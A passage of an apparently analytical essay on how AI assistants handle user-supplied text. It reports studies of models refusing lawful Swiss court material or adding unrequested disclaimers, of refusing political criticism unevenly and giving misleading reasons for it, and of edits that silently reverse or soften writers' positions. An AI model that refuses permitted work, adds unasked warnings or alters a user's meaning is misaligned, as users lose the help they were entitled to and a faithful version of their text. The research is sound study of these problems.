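Two other changes could affect editing. OpenAI has dropped most of its detailed style rules so that, as Cornelißen reports, style depends more on what users prefer. That should make it easier for the model to keep a writer's own voice. Under the new version, the model should also follow relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The effect on transformation tasks depends largely on which profession's norms the model follows,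 since a newspaper editor may cut an insult that a translator would have to keep.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude also allows persuasive writing at a user's request. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the 2026 revision has, if anything, widened the difference.

An approach based on character works better in the cases that the transformation exception handles badly. A model that uses its judgement can treat a moderator differently from a propagandist without first classifying the leaflet by tier. But users can't look up in advance how the model will judge their text, and the model's own opinions can more easily affect the result, even if nobody intends them to.

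OpenAI's rules are specific enough to set out case by case. The table follows their October 2025 wording, with "probably" where that wording is unclear. None of the answers depends on whether the model agrees with the text. Wherever the model helps, the rule against unrequested changes applies by default.

| Text the user supplies | Would the model write it? | May it correct or translate it? | May it make it more persuasive? |
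|---|---|---|---|
| Letter for or against gun control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political letter targeted at one demographic group | No | Yes, under the exception | Probably not |
| Leaflet demeaning a protected group | No | Yes, under the exception, unless it also facilitates something illicit | Probably not |
| Pamphlet recruiting for a terrorist group | No | Probably not for a recruiter; probably yes for a researcher | No |
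| Plan for a crime, from a user who intends to commit it | No | No | No |
| Sexual content involving minors | No | No | No |

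## Refusals, warnings and unequal help across assistants

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court gives its staff AI models, run on the court's own computers, to draft translations and summaries. The staff know the languages involved, so they can check every draft. Criminal rulings can describe rape, child abuse and violence in detail, and the models routinely refuse to process them or add warnings nobody asked for.

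Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a test for this problem in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*. From 648 passages in the court's public rulings, they kept the 100 most severe, regardless of whether models had refused them. They put each passage into German, French, Italian and English, and wrote 5,200 requests for a translation or a summary. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered every request three times. Three other models judged by majority vote whether each reply was a refusal and whether it contained a disclaimer.

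| Model | Refused summaries | Refused translations | Summaries with disclaimer | Translations with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

Gemma refused about as often as Qwen, but it attached a disclaimer to more than a quarter of its translations, which a count of refusals alone would miss. In one summary, it called the events "a horrific act of sexual abuse" and warned that the topic was deeply disturbing. Wuhrmann and colleagues point out that court staff could take such comments as attempts to influence how they see a case.

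Most of these criminal law passages concern sexual offences, including offences against children, and none was chosen for a political position, so the results are not evidence about viewpoint. The rates also come from the hardest material and would be much lower for the court's routine work. Some refusals may be what the developer intended, because GPT-OSS is an OpenAI model and OpenAI's transformation exception does not extend to sexual content involving minors. Still, these users had supplied lawful text for a legitimate purpose, and the help they got depended heavily on which model they had.

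Refusals and disclaimers also depended on language. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of those into German. Gemma added a disclaimer to 41.2% of its translations into English and to between 20% and 24% of those into the other languages. Apertus added one to 20.4% of its translations into English and 2.3% of those into Italian. GPT-OSS, by contrast, had its lowest refusal rate in English. Writing the instruction in the language of the passage instead of the language of the output multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS.

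Wuhrmann and colleagues suspect that developers apply safety training unevenly across languages. Some of the difference between languages could come from the passages themselves, since three of the four versions of each passage are machine translations. But translation can't explain the effect of the instruction, because the passage stayed the same in that comparison.

### Editing political posts

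Posts about abortion or Donald Trump are much closer to the gun letters. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models real Twitter posts for and against six subjects, including feminism, atheism and climate change. They asked the models to improve each post, polish it or make it more engaging, much as LinkedIn's post-improvement button did for more than two years before the company withdrew it. They mainly studied how finished edits shift a writer's position, so they counted refusals only to exclude them.

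There were few refusals to remove. Seven of the nine models refused about 1% of the requests or less, Mistral's Ministral 3 refused 1.85%, and GPT-OSS 20B refused 8.89%. When asked to turn a supplied argument into a post, on subjects that included gun control, every model refused less than 1.2% of the time. Tsirtsis and colleagues attribute the refusals to hate speech and other offensive content in some of the originals.

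OpenAI made both GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model in the group that users can't download. Luna refused 0.45% of the requests to improve a post, about a twentieth of the GPT-OSS rate. A company's published rules are therefore a poor guide to how any one of its models will behave.

These rates combine posts from both sides, so there could be unequal treatment that they don't show, but they also limit how large it could be. If half the posts were on each side and all of Luna's refusals fell on one side, Luna would have refused about 0.9% of that side's posts and none of the other's. For GPT-OSS, the figure would be nearly 18%, a serious inequality. A model could also concentrate its refusals on one side of one subject, which would barely change an average over six subjects.

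The count may also be too low. Tsirtsis and colleagues told the judging model to accept any reply that could itself be a social media post, even a moralising one. A plea for respectful discussion would therefore count as a successful edit of a user's attack on feminism. The test also could not measure disclaimers, because the models had instructions to return only the finished post.

Older results show how quickly this behaviour changes. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined translations from English into eight languages by eight models. Refusal was the most common way the models departed from a plain translation. GPT-4 almost never refused, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was considerably more sensitive than the others to potentially harmful or copyrighted content. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large more often declined to translate web addresses,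 emojis and computer code, which are not natural language.

Social media text accounted for 68% of the refusals and news for 3%. This gap doesn't establish that the models were biased against ordinary people's opinions, because social media posts are also full of emojis and links, which may have contributed to the refusals.

Kot, Koszowski and colleagues (2025) reported in *MultiSlav* that in March 2024, Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 declined to translate a few sentences on controversial subjects. Google's own translation service, Google Translate, translated all of them. A user refused by PaLM-2 could quickly get the translation there instead, which supports OpenAI's argument that refusing a mechanical task often prevents nothing.

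### When the model does the writing

Researchers have studied political bias more closely in text that models write from scratch, which is only indirect evidence about editing. A model may decline to write a leaflet but correct one the user has already written, as OpenAI's transformation exception sometimes requires. A model that writes from scratch also has to choose the arguments, so a weak result may come from a lack of good material rather than reluctance to help.

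Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* uses a method similar to comparing the two gun letters. Each pair of prompts makes the same kind of request from opposing political perspectives, and a model grades how even-handed the two replies are. Anthropic also measured refusals and whether replies acknowledge opposing perspectives, each separately. It used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, then repeated the grading with OpenAI's GPT-5 on a sample of 250 prompts.

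The graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite and neutral but did not do what the user asked, for instance because it only called the issue complex. It also passed some pairs in which both users got help but one text was clearly better argued. Claude marked such pairs as uneven.

Claude's stricter standard fits equal access better, since a user who gets a polite evasion has not received the same help as one who gets a finished text. But Anthropic used its own model to grade its own models, and a rival's grader would presumably have given Llama 4 a better score. Rankings of even-handedness are hard to interpret without knowing how the grader scores polite evasions.

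*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) offers one way to compare the effort an assistant puts into writing for each side. Chalkidis gave OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini realistic requests for one-sided writing, and three judging models scored each result from 0 (neutral) to 2 (wholly on one side). Texts calling for urgent climate action averaged 1.98, but those for the opposing side averaged only 1.00. Texts favouring more immigration averaged 1.82, and those favouring restriction 0.85. The gap was smaller on artificial intelligence, where sceptical texts scored 1.74 and optimistic ones 1.38.

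Chalkidis treats these scores mainly as a sign that the model follows instructions. The model did take whichever side the user wanted, but it took one side much further than the other. It may have put less effort into one side, or the requests for that side may have called for more moderate text, although Chalkidis had instructed the model that generated the requests to match the two sides in intensity. If two users on opposite sides each asked for a more forceful letter and got similarly unequal results, neither would have reason to suspect it.

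*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, reports the largest differences between models. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It asked each model for a protest flyer criticising a leader or institution and a limerick satirising the same target. Half the targets were in countries that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and half in places that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board wrote every request in English and sent it from Australia.

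On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about restrictive countries and 14% of the others. The table gives the Board's figures for eight of the ten.

| Model | Refused criticism of permissive governments | Refused criticism of restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
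| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

A model can refuse often and still refuse evenly. GPT-5.2 turned away many more critics of permissive governments than Gemini 3 Pro did, but it treated critics of permissive and restrictive governments almost identically. The developer's country does not reliably predict refusals, since the American Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused more criticism of restrictive governments than either of the Chinese DeepSeek models.

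Some refusals cited local law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer about the king of Thailand, citing the country's ban on insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. Local law can't fully explain the refusals, however, because Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and only 7.5% of those about the other permissive countries. The Oversight Board could not determine the cause, which might be the training data, how developers shaped the models' behaviour, or deliberate restrictions.

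The reasons the models gave do not help us find out. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer criticising President Erdoğan of Turkey, it wrote that its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". It then produced the flyer all five times for both Donald Trump and King Charles. A user who saw only the refusal would have thought the rule was neutral.

This inequality is striking, but it isn't quite between viewpoints, because criticism of Xi Jinping and criticism of Donald Trump are about different people. To test whether viewpoint affects a model's refusals, the Board would also have had to ask for a flyer praising Xi. A model that declined both flyers would be avoiding the subject, while one that wrote only the praise would be taking sides. User safety could also explain some refusals, because a protest flyer can put someone in Thailand in prison but not someone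 in London. Most of the models that refused did so more often for flyers than for poems, which fits this explanation, though it hardly applies to an Australian who is in no danger.

Human Rights in China, a campaign group, found a similar contrast in the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to the group's *Digital Rights Report* (2026), the model avoided evaluating Xi or the Communist Party and suggested another topic, but gave a direct and detailed evaluation of Trump. These results don't show whether the model would also refuse to correct the grammar in a student's essay criticising Xi. Many assistants decline to give political opinions but will edit other people's.

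### What a proper test would need

Assistants clearly differ in how often they refuse or comment on the same supplied text. Several models current in March 2026 were also much less willing to criticise some governments than others. But none of these studies reports how often a model declined to edit the user's own writing for each side of a dispute, so they don't show whether any assistant is more willing to correct one of the two gun letters than the other.

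A tester needs more than a handful of runs to find out. If the assistant declines the anti-control letter one time in five, a tester who submits it in five separate conversations has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no refusals. In the Swiss test, chance accounted for 27% of the variation in how models responded.

The other 73% came from stable differences between requests, so adding new pairs is more useful than repeating one. The new pairs should cover abortion, immigration, taxes and other subjects, including some where the model's own answers lean left and some where they lean right.

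The pairs also need controls. Some versions of the gun letters should swap the shooting and the burglary, so that neither side always has the graver anecdote. In those versions, the opponent of gun control would have a cousin whose town loosened its rules and has not had a shooting since, and the supporter would have a cousin whose town tightened them and has not had a burglary since. A third letter, equally angry and badly spelled, could complain about cars parked on the pavement. If the assistant declines that one too, the anger probably triggers the refusal, rather than the subject of guns.

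Tests should cover several kinds of request, because an assistant's refusals and warnings can vary with the task. In the Swiss test, GPT-OSS refused twice as many summaries as translations, while Gemma added disclaimers to three times as many translations as summaries. Testers should therefore ask for a spelling check, a translation, a summary and a more forceful version of each gun letter, and report the results for each task separately. An assistant could well correct both letters equally well but strengthen one more than the other.

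The tester should also score refusals, disclaimers and effort separately, because a single helpfulness score could hide a bad result on one behind a good result on another. The refusal score has to include polite evasions, which the Oversight Board counted and GPT-5 sometimes let through. Disclaimers need a careful definition because most of the extra commentary that Briakou and colleagues found in translations was alternative versions for different contexts, which can be useful. A reminder that gun violence is a serious issue is a disclaimer, but a note explaining why "hothead" became *tête brûlée* and not *forcené* is part of a translator's job.

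Effort is the hardest of the three to score. A tester can score a spelling check by counting the corrected mistakes, but when the request is to make the letters more forceful, someone has to judge how much each improved. Readers from both sides of the gun debate could do this without knowing which assistant produced the text, so that supporters of gun control are not the only judges of whether the letter against it has become more persuasive. If models do the judging, they should come from several companies, though even that has limits. Wuhrmann and colleagues also tried to score whether models had sanitised the court's passages, but dropped the measure because the judging models' scores did not agree.

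Small choices in the wording of requests can also change the result. Many studies insert a subject and a stance into a fixed template, such as "Write a reply to an article about X". Chalkidis compared such templates with more natural requests that a model had generated from real examples. When the requests were for pro-Israel writing, GPT 5.4 mini's texts averaged 1.02 on his two-point scale with the natural requests but 0.06, practically neutral, with the templates. A researcher who used only the templates might have reported that the model would not argue for Israel, when the templates had never made clear what the text was supposed to argue.

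GPT 5.4 mini also refused more of the templated requests (5%) than the natural ones (2%), and Chalkidis thinks the templates' more leading phrasing may be the reason. When the requests were meant to be neutral, the templates made the model look 0.42 points more partisan on average. On climate change, for example, the template mentioned "the appropriate policy response", which assumes that some response is needed.

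Closely matched letters, such as the gun letters, make a good comparison but look artificial. In Chalkidis's study, models picked out templated requests as unrealistic more sharply than people did. He did not test whether this changes how they respond, but a model that recognises a test may well behave better than it would with a real user. A sensible compromise is to use both closely matched letters and real ones that independent readers have paired for length, emotional intensity and quality. If both sets show the same inequality, the artificial wording is unlikely to be the cause.

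Finally, the tester has to decide which version of an assistant to test, and in which languages. The Oversight Board tested only in English, and it tested the underlying models with the cloud companies' extra safety filters switched off, so its results do not describe what people see in a chatbot app. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports on a separate study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but said in Chinese that the answer depends on the definition. Both letters in a pair therefore have to be in the same language, and the test should be repeated in several languages.

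An ordinary research group could do all of this. A hundred pairs of letters, four kinds of request and ten runs of each would produce 8,000 replies per assistant in one language, fewer than the 15,600 the Swiss team collected from each model it tested.

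## How edits change the writer's position without being asked

An assistant can accept both gun letters and correct them with equal care, yet still change what they argue. Tsirtsis and colleagues designed their experiment to measure this kind of change. They had nine models improve Twitter posts on six subjects and turn one-sentence arguments into posts on eight. Abortion was in both sets, so there were 13 subjects in all, including gun control, the death penalty, the minimum wage and school uniforms. Every request included an instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning", and the researchers collected five replies to each of three wordings.

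Tsirtsis and colleagues scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after editing, to see whether the models followed their instructions. They used five embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Each model compared the text with the average of the human texts labelled "in favour" and the average of those labelled "against". The five results were combined into one score, with more weight given to the more accurate models. The bias of an edit is the new score minus the old one. If a post against gun control goes from 0.20 to 0.30 and a post for it goes from 0.80 to 0.90, both edits have a bias of +0.10, although the first weakens the writer's position and the second strengthens it.

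### Which way the edits lean

Google's Gemma 3 12B moved Twitter posts in favour of five of the six subjects (feminism, abortion, accepting climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump) and against the sixth, atheism. The other models showed much the same bias, except in a few cases where it was too small to distinguish from zero. Edits to posts about gun control leaned in favour of it.

These averages exclude edits that reversed the user's position, because Tsirtsis and colleagues assumed that users would not publish a post that contradicted their own view. The researchers counted those edits separately, and the table gives the rates for Gemma and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

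| Subject | Gemma: for to against | Gemma: against to for | Luna: for to against | Luna: against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control (from arguments) | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty (from arguments) | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Accepting climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
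| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

Luna turned about one in five arguments against gun control into a post that scored as supporting it, and about one in 180 arguments for gun control into a post that scored as opposing it. Both tasks involve much more than checking spelling, and a model given a single sentence has to guess the context. The rates would probably be far lower if the model were correcting someone's letter.

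Some changes of position look like missed sarcasm. One Twitter user mocked the United Nations for worrying about ice cracking in summer and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Mistral's Ministral 3 returned a sincere warning about Arctic ice and changed the hashtag to "#ClimateAction". Other changes are harder to excuse, as when Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a post with the hashtag "#AbortionIsMurder" into one with "#ProChoice".

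Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether models simply push texts towards what they would say themselves. They had the models complete a statement about each subject that began with "I believe that", and scored the results in the same way. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and the bias of its edits was 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so stated opinions account for only about a sixth of the variation in bias.

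The models spoke favourably of atheism but tended to shift posts against it when editing, although Luna's few switches leaned slightly towards it. The printed examples suggest that this happened because the models replaced sneers with something uplifting and removed the writer's position in the process. One user wrote that Jesus "wasn't real", and Gemma returned a post about how his story "continues to inspire and challenge us". Another asked whether the country was desperate enough to consider a woman over 60 as president, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B returned praise for her experience.

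A general tendency to make prose more uplifting would also explain why Gemma's edits favoured both Clinton and Trump, which a political leaning could hardly explain. It doesn't obviously account for the lopsided results on gun control, so it is probably only part of the explanation. Whatever the cause, a provider can't assume that a model that gives balanced answers about guns will also edit letters about guns in a balanced way.

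### How far to trust the scores

The scoring software agreed with human labels on 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments, but on only 82% of the posts about feminism and 83% of the arguments about gun control. Tsirtsis and colleagues used only originals whose side the software had identified correctly. Nobody labelled the edited versions, so some of the reported switches must be mistakes.

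Random mistakes would turn up in both directions, though, and Luna's switches on gun control ran about 38 to 1 in one direction. Errors could produce that only if they were lopsided, for instance if polished prose in general resembled the writing of gun control supporters. On abortion, the software did about as well when it judged tweets by comparing them with the arguments, or arguments by comparing them with the tweets, so a change of format does not seem to make it less accurate. But people wrote both of those sets, so this result doesn't show how well the software handles prose that a model has polished.

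Regression to the mean is another possible source of error. Scores include some random error, so a post that scored 0.05 will tend to score a little higher the next time and one that scored 0.95 a little lower, even if the model barely changed them. Tsirtsis and colleagues drew equal numbers of posts from each side, so these shifts should roughly cancel out unless the scores on one side are noisier. Regression to the mean is also a poor explanation for texts that move away from the middle, such as a wry feminist post whose score rose from 0.70 to 0.97 when Llama rewrote it.

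The missing outputs matter less. Refusals were rare, and leaving out the switches probably makes the bias look smaller than it was, because most switches were in the direction of the bias. The overall pattern was similar with the switches included.

Tsirtsis and colleagues checked their scores by instructing Gemma to hold seven political views, ranging from strongly conservative through neutral to strongly liberal. As expected, liberal instructions raised the scores for Clinton and lowered those for Trump, while conservative instructions weakened and then reversed the bias in favour of abortion. The scores therefore do respond to politics, but they could all be too high or too low by the same amount, so the check doesn't establish which score means no bias. To find that score, a researcher could have human editors polish the same posts and then score their versions too.

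### How people revise the same essays

Abdulhai and colleagues compared AI edits with human revisions of the same essays. In 2021, 86 university students had each written an essay for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised the essay themselves. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They tried five instructions: improve the essay generally, make only necessary corrections, fix the grammar without changing the content, finish the essay, or expand it.

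The students' own revisions were small and went in many directions, while all three models made larger changes in roughly the same direction. One measure compares how often two drafts use each word, with 0 meaning no difference. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. When asked for a general revision, Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.48, and GPT-5 mini often exceeded 0.7. Even when told to make only necessary corrections, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives.

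These findings concern wording. The measure of direction uses embeddings, which respond to style as well as content, so a large movement could mean a new argument or just stiffer prose. The evidence that the models changed the writers' conclusions is thinner. It does happen, even with the grammar instruction, as when a model reversed a student's reason for doubting self-driving cars. Abdulhai and colleagues also describe the edited essays as drifting towards support for the cars, but they give examples of changed conclusions without counting them, so we can't tell how many essays were affected.

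The expert's comments are unlikely to be the main cause of the drift. The models received them along with the grammar instruction, and they could concern claims, evidence and reasoning, so a request for better evidence could conflict with the instruction to leave the content alone. But when Abdulhai and colleagues ran some of the revisions without the comments, the emotional language in the essays changed even more.

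Their other experiment did count conclusions. In it, 55 people could use GPT-4o-mini while writing about money and happiness, and 45 wrote without AI. A larger model then sorted the essays by whether they argued for, argued against or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who had the model write a large part of the text than among those without AI. This increase is relative, so if 30 in 100 unaided writers had stayed neutral, about 51 in 100 heavy users would have. People who used the model mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like the unaided ones.

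The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. About 27 used it heavily. People without a firm opinion may be more likely to do that, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. The groups were also small, everyone wrote on the same question, and GPT-4o-mini was far weaker than the assistants people use now. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else.

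### Milder words and firmer positions

Models also soften language when nobody mentions tone. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected sentences containing slurs and other sensitive expressions and asked GPT-4o-mini only to paraphrase them. Ten linguists rated a sample of the originals and paraphrases without knowing which were which. Of the originals rated derogatory, 58.9% had paraphrases rated informal or polite, while 87.1% of the polite ones stayed polite. Inconsistent rating would produce similar numbers of shifts in both directions, but shifts towards milder language were clearly more common. Few people will mind losing a slur, but a model with this tendency could also remove "hothead" and "disgrace".

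Much stronger models change style in a similar way. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked them to improve each story while preserving its meaning. For each of the 13 style features he measured, all three models shifted the stories in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31%, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The effects were slightly larger when he asked the models only to "rewrite" the stories.

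The rewritten stories stayed close to the originals in meaning by an embedding measure, so these models seem to change style much more readily than content. But that measure could easily miss the loss of a single "not". The rewrites also contained fewer connectives such as "because" and "therefore", which a story can often do without but a polemic needs to link its claims into an argument.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied how such changes affect readers' impressions of the writer. In their main experiment, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's numerical rating of the proposal, their notes or their full paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. About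 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing which involved AI. On scales of 0 to 100, AI made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident, but 3.7 points less angry. An edit that removes insults from a letter could therefore still make its writer seem more extreme.

The changes were smaller when the model had more of the writer's own text. Across 20 such scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the model saw only a rating, 6.0 when it was asked to "improve" a full paragraph, and 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" one.

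Models seem to strengthen a stance when they are given one and hedge when they aren't. This likely explains why the paragraphs in Röttger and colleagues' study were more extreme, while the essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' trial were neutral. Röttger and colleagues' writers had already taken a position and passed it to the model, whereas heavy users in the other trial could leave the position to the model.

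Making everyone look more extreme isn't directional bias. A model could do it equally to both gun letters and still misrepresent both writers.

### How small shifts could add up

A small change to one post may hardly matter, but the same model edits posts for many people who read one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this by adapting a model of opinion that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Everyone has an opinion between 0 and 1. At each step, a person's new opinion is a mixture of their starting view and the average of what their neighbours in the network appear to think:

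new opinion = λ × starting view + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' edited views

The weight λ measures stubbornness. Tsirtsis and colleagues add AI editing to the model. Before anyone reads a post, the AI changes the opinion in it from x to mx + (1 − m)ν, where m is the weight given to the writer's own view and ν is the one opinion the AI leaves unchanged. The AI acts like an extra neighbour whom everyone hears and whose opinion never changes.

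Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, with ν = 0.7, m = 0.9 and λ = 0.2. The first edit moves each post from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52. After people read one another's edited posts, their opinion is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516. They then write new posts, the AI edits those to about 0.534, and opinion rises to about 0.528. The increases get smaller because each person's starting view pulls them back. Opinion settles where x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.07), which gives x = 0.156 / 0.28, or about 0.557. The first edit moved each post by 0.02, but repeated editing moves the average opinion by 0.057, nearly three times as far.

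If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the long-run shift equals the average effect of one edit on the starting views, multiplied by (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)). In the example, this multiplier is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9. It depends heavily on stubbornness. If the weight on starting views is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the multiplier falls to 0.91, so the long-run shift is slightly smaller than the effect of one edit.

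Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on real networks, including one of about 81,000 Twitter users. They replaced the simple formula with curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits and assumed that 60% of users had every post edited. Average opinion on abortion moved in the direction of Gemma's bias, by up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single round of edits. The shift was larger when users were less stubborn, and largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the edits favoured the smaller side.

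These simulations use a real network but assume how people respond to posts. People in the model absorb a fixed share of whatever their neighbours post, and nobody suspects an edited post or changes their own post back. The simple formula also pulls every opinion towards the same point, so it can't represent Röttger and colleagues' finding that writers seem more extreme. The simulations show how far opinion would move if people responded this way, but experiments are needed to test whether they do.

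### Whether writers and readers change their minds

In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and their answers in a survey afterwards. But it was designed to supply opinions, and an editor that only softens a few words would presumably influence the writer less.

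Röttger and colleagues also tested 8,798 readers, who trusted writers more if the writers had used AI. The more the AI writing distorted the writer, the more it persuaded these readers. An edit that misrepresents the writer may therefore make the text more effective, which gives the writer a reason to keep it.

Persuasion has much less effect when it has to fit into ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for everyday tasks. With some participants, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. After eight weeks, these participants' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point of support. A single openly persuasive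 conversation moved other participants by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect was growing.

One reason for the small effect is that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, 40% of the targeted users never encountered the subject. But even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations among them, so this can't be the only reason. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Users' opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

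Editing avoids the chatbot's main difficulty, which is getting onto the subject, because a person who pastes in a letter about gun control has already raised it. But each edit also has a weaker effect. Replacing "disgrace" with "concern" gives the writer no new argument, and a newspaper reader sees that letter among many others. The network model depends on a biased edit influencing the writer, then the reader, then what that reader writes next, but no experiment here follows that whole sequence. Good evidence shows that editing changes what people appear to believe, and some evidence shows that it affects readers of a single text, but the large shift in public opinion has so far appeared only in simulations.

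### Instructions, warnings and tracked changes

Of the three senses of neutrality, only faithfulness clearly fails. The models accepted nearly all the texts, so equal access may be intact. Whether equal effect suffers depends on shifts in opinion that nobody has yet observed outside a simulation. Faithfulness fails even if no reader changes their mind, because the letter no longer matches what its writer meant. When the changes also favour one side, as they did on gun control, writers on the other side lose more of their intended meaning.

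Telling the model to be faithful helps only a little. Tsirtsis and colleagues found bias even when they included an instruction to keep the user's meaning. When van Nuenen asked for the author's voice and emotional tone to stay the same, the changes in style shrank by 32% on average, but most still went in the same direction. The instruction did more to stop models from adding emotional words than from removing "I" and "my". Röttger and colleagues added a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance, but it did not significantly reduce how extreme the writers seemed. They then trained software to choose the draft, out of several, that distorted the writer's stance least. This reduced the distortion, but users were less willing to accept the result.

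An instruction can also create a bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested Grok, which explains other people's posts to readers on X, on 78 posts about abortion. Its explanations backed anti-abortion posts much more often than posts supporting abortion rights. The team traced most of the difference to one line in X's instructions, which encouraged "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, the bias was no longer statistically significant. Explaining a post is different from editing one, but a provider whose editing tool leans one way should check its own instructions before blaming the model.

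General warnings to users seem useless. Röttger and colleagues told some writers that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, an effect most writers had said they did not want. Unwarned writers edited the AI's paragraphs about 23% of the time. Warned writers edited them no more often and were no less likely to prefer them. In the main experiment, people preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. They may sometimes be right, since a writer can recognise a firmer sentence as what they had been trying to say. But their approval is weak evidence of this if they haven't noticed what changed.

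Tracked changes address this directly. A warning only alerts the writer that something may be wrong, whereas a tracked change shows "hothead" crossed out and "unsuitable person" in its place, and the writer can reject it at once. Ordinary comparison software can produce the marks from the original and edited texts, so the writer doesn't have to rely on the model's description of its edits. A spelling check of either gun letter should produce exactly three marks, and a fourth would show that the assistant had changed more than the spelling.

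Heavier revisions are harder to check this way. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) point out that models often make scattered changes that depend on one another, so a writer can't accept one and reject another without breaking the sentence. They trained a small Llama model to propose self-contained edits that make heated arguments more appropriate for a discussion. In automatic tests, 67% of its edits stayed close to the original meaning, read fluently and followed human editing patterns, compared with 54% before training.

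Ziegenbein and colleagues then ran the same arguments through the model 11 times. Each edit stayed close to the sentence it changed, but the edits accumulated and the arguments drifted from the originals. Human judges comparing versions for overall quality still ranked the eleventh-round version first 82% of the time. The edits marked in the latest round will not show how far the text has moved, so a writer who goes through several rounds with an assistant should compare the final version with their first draft.

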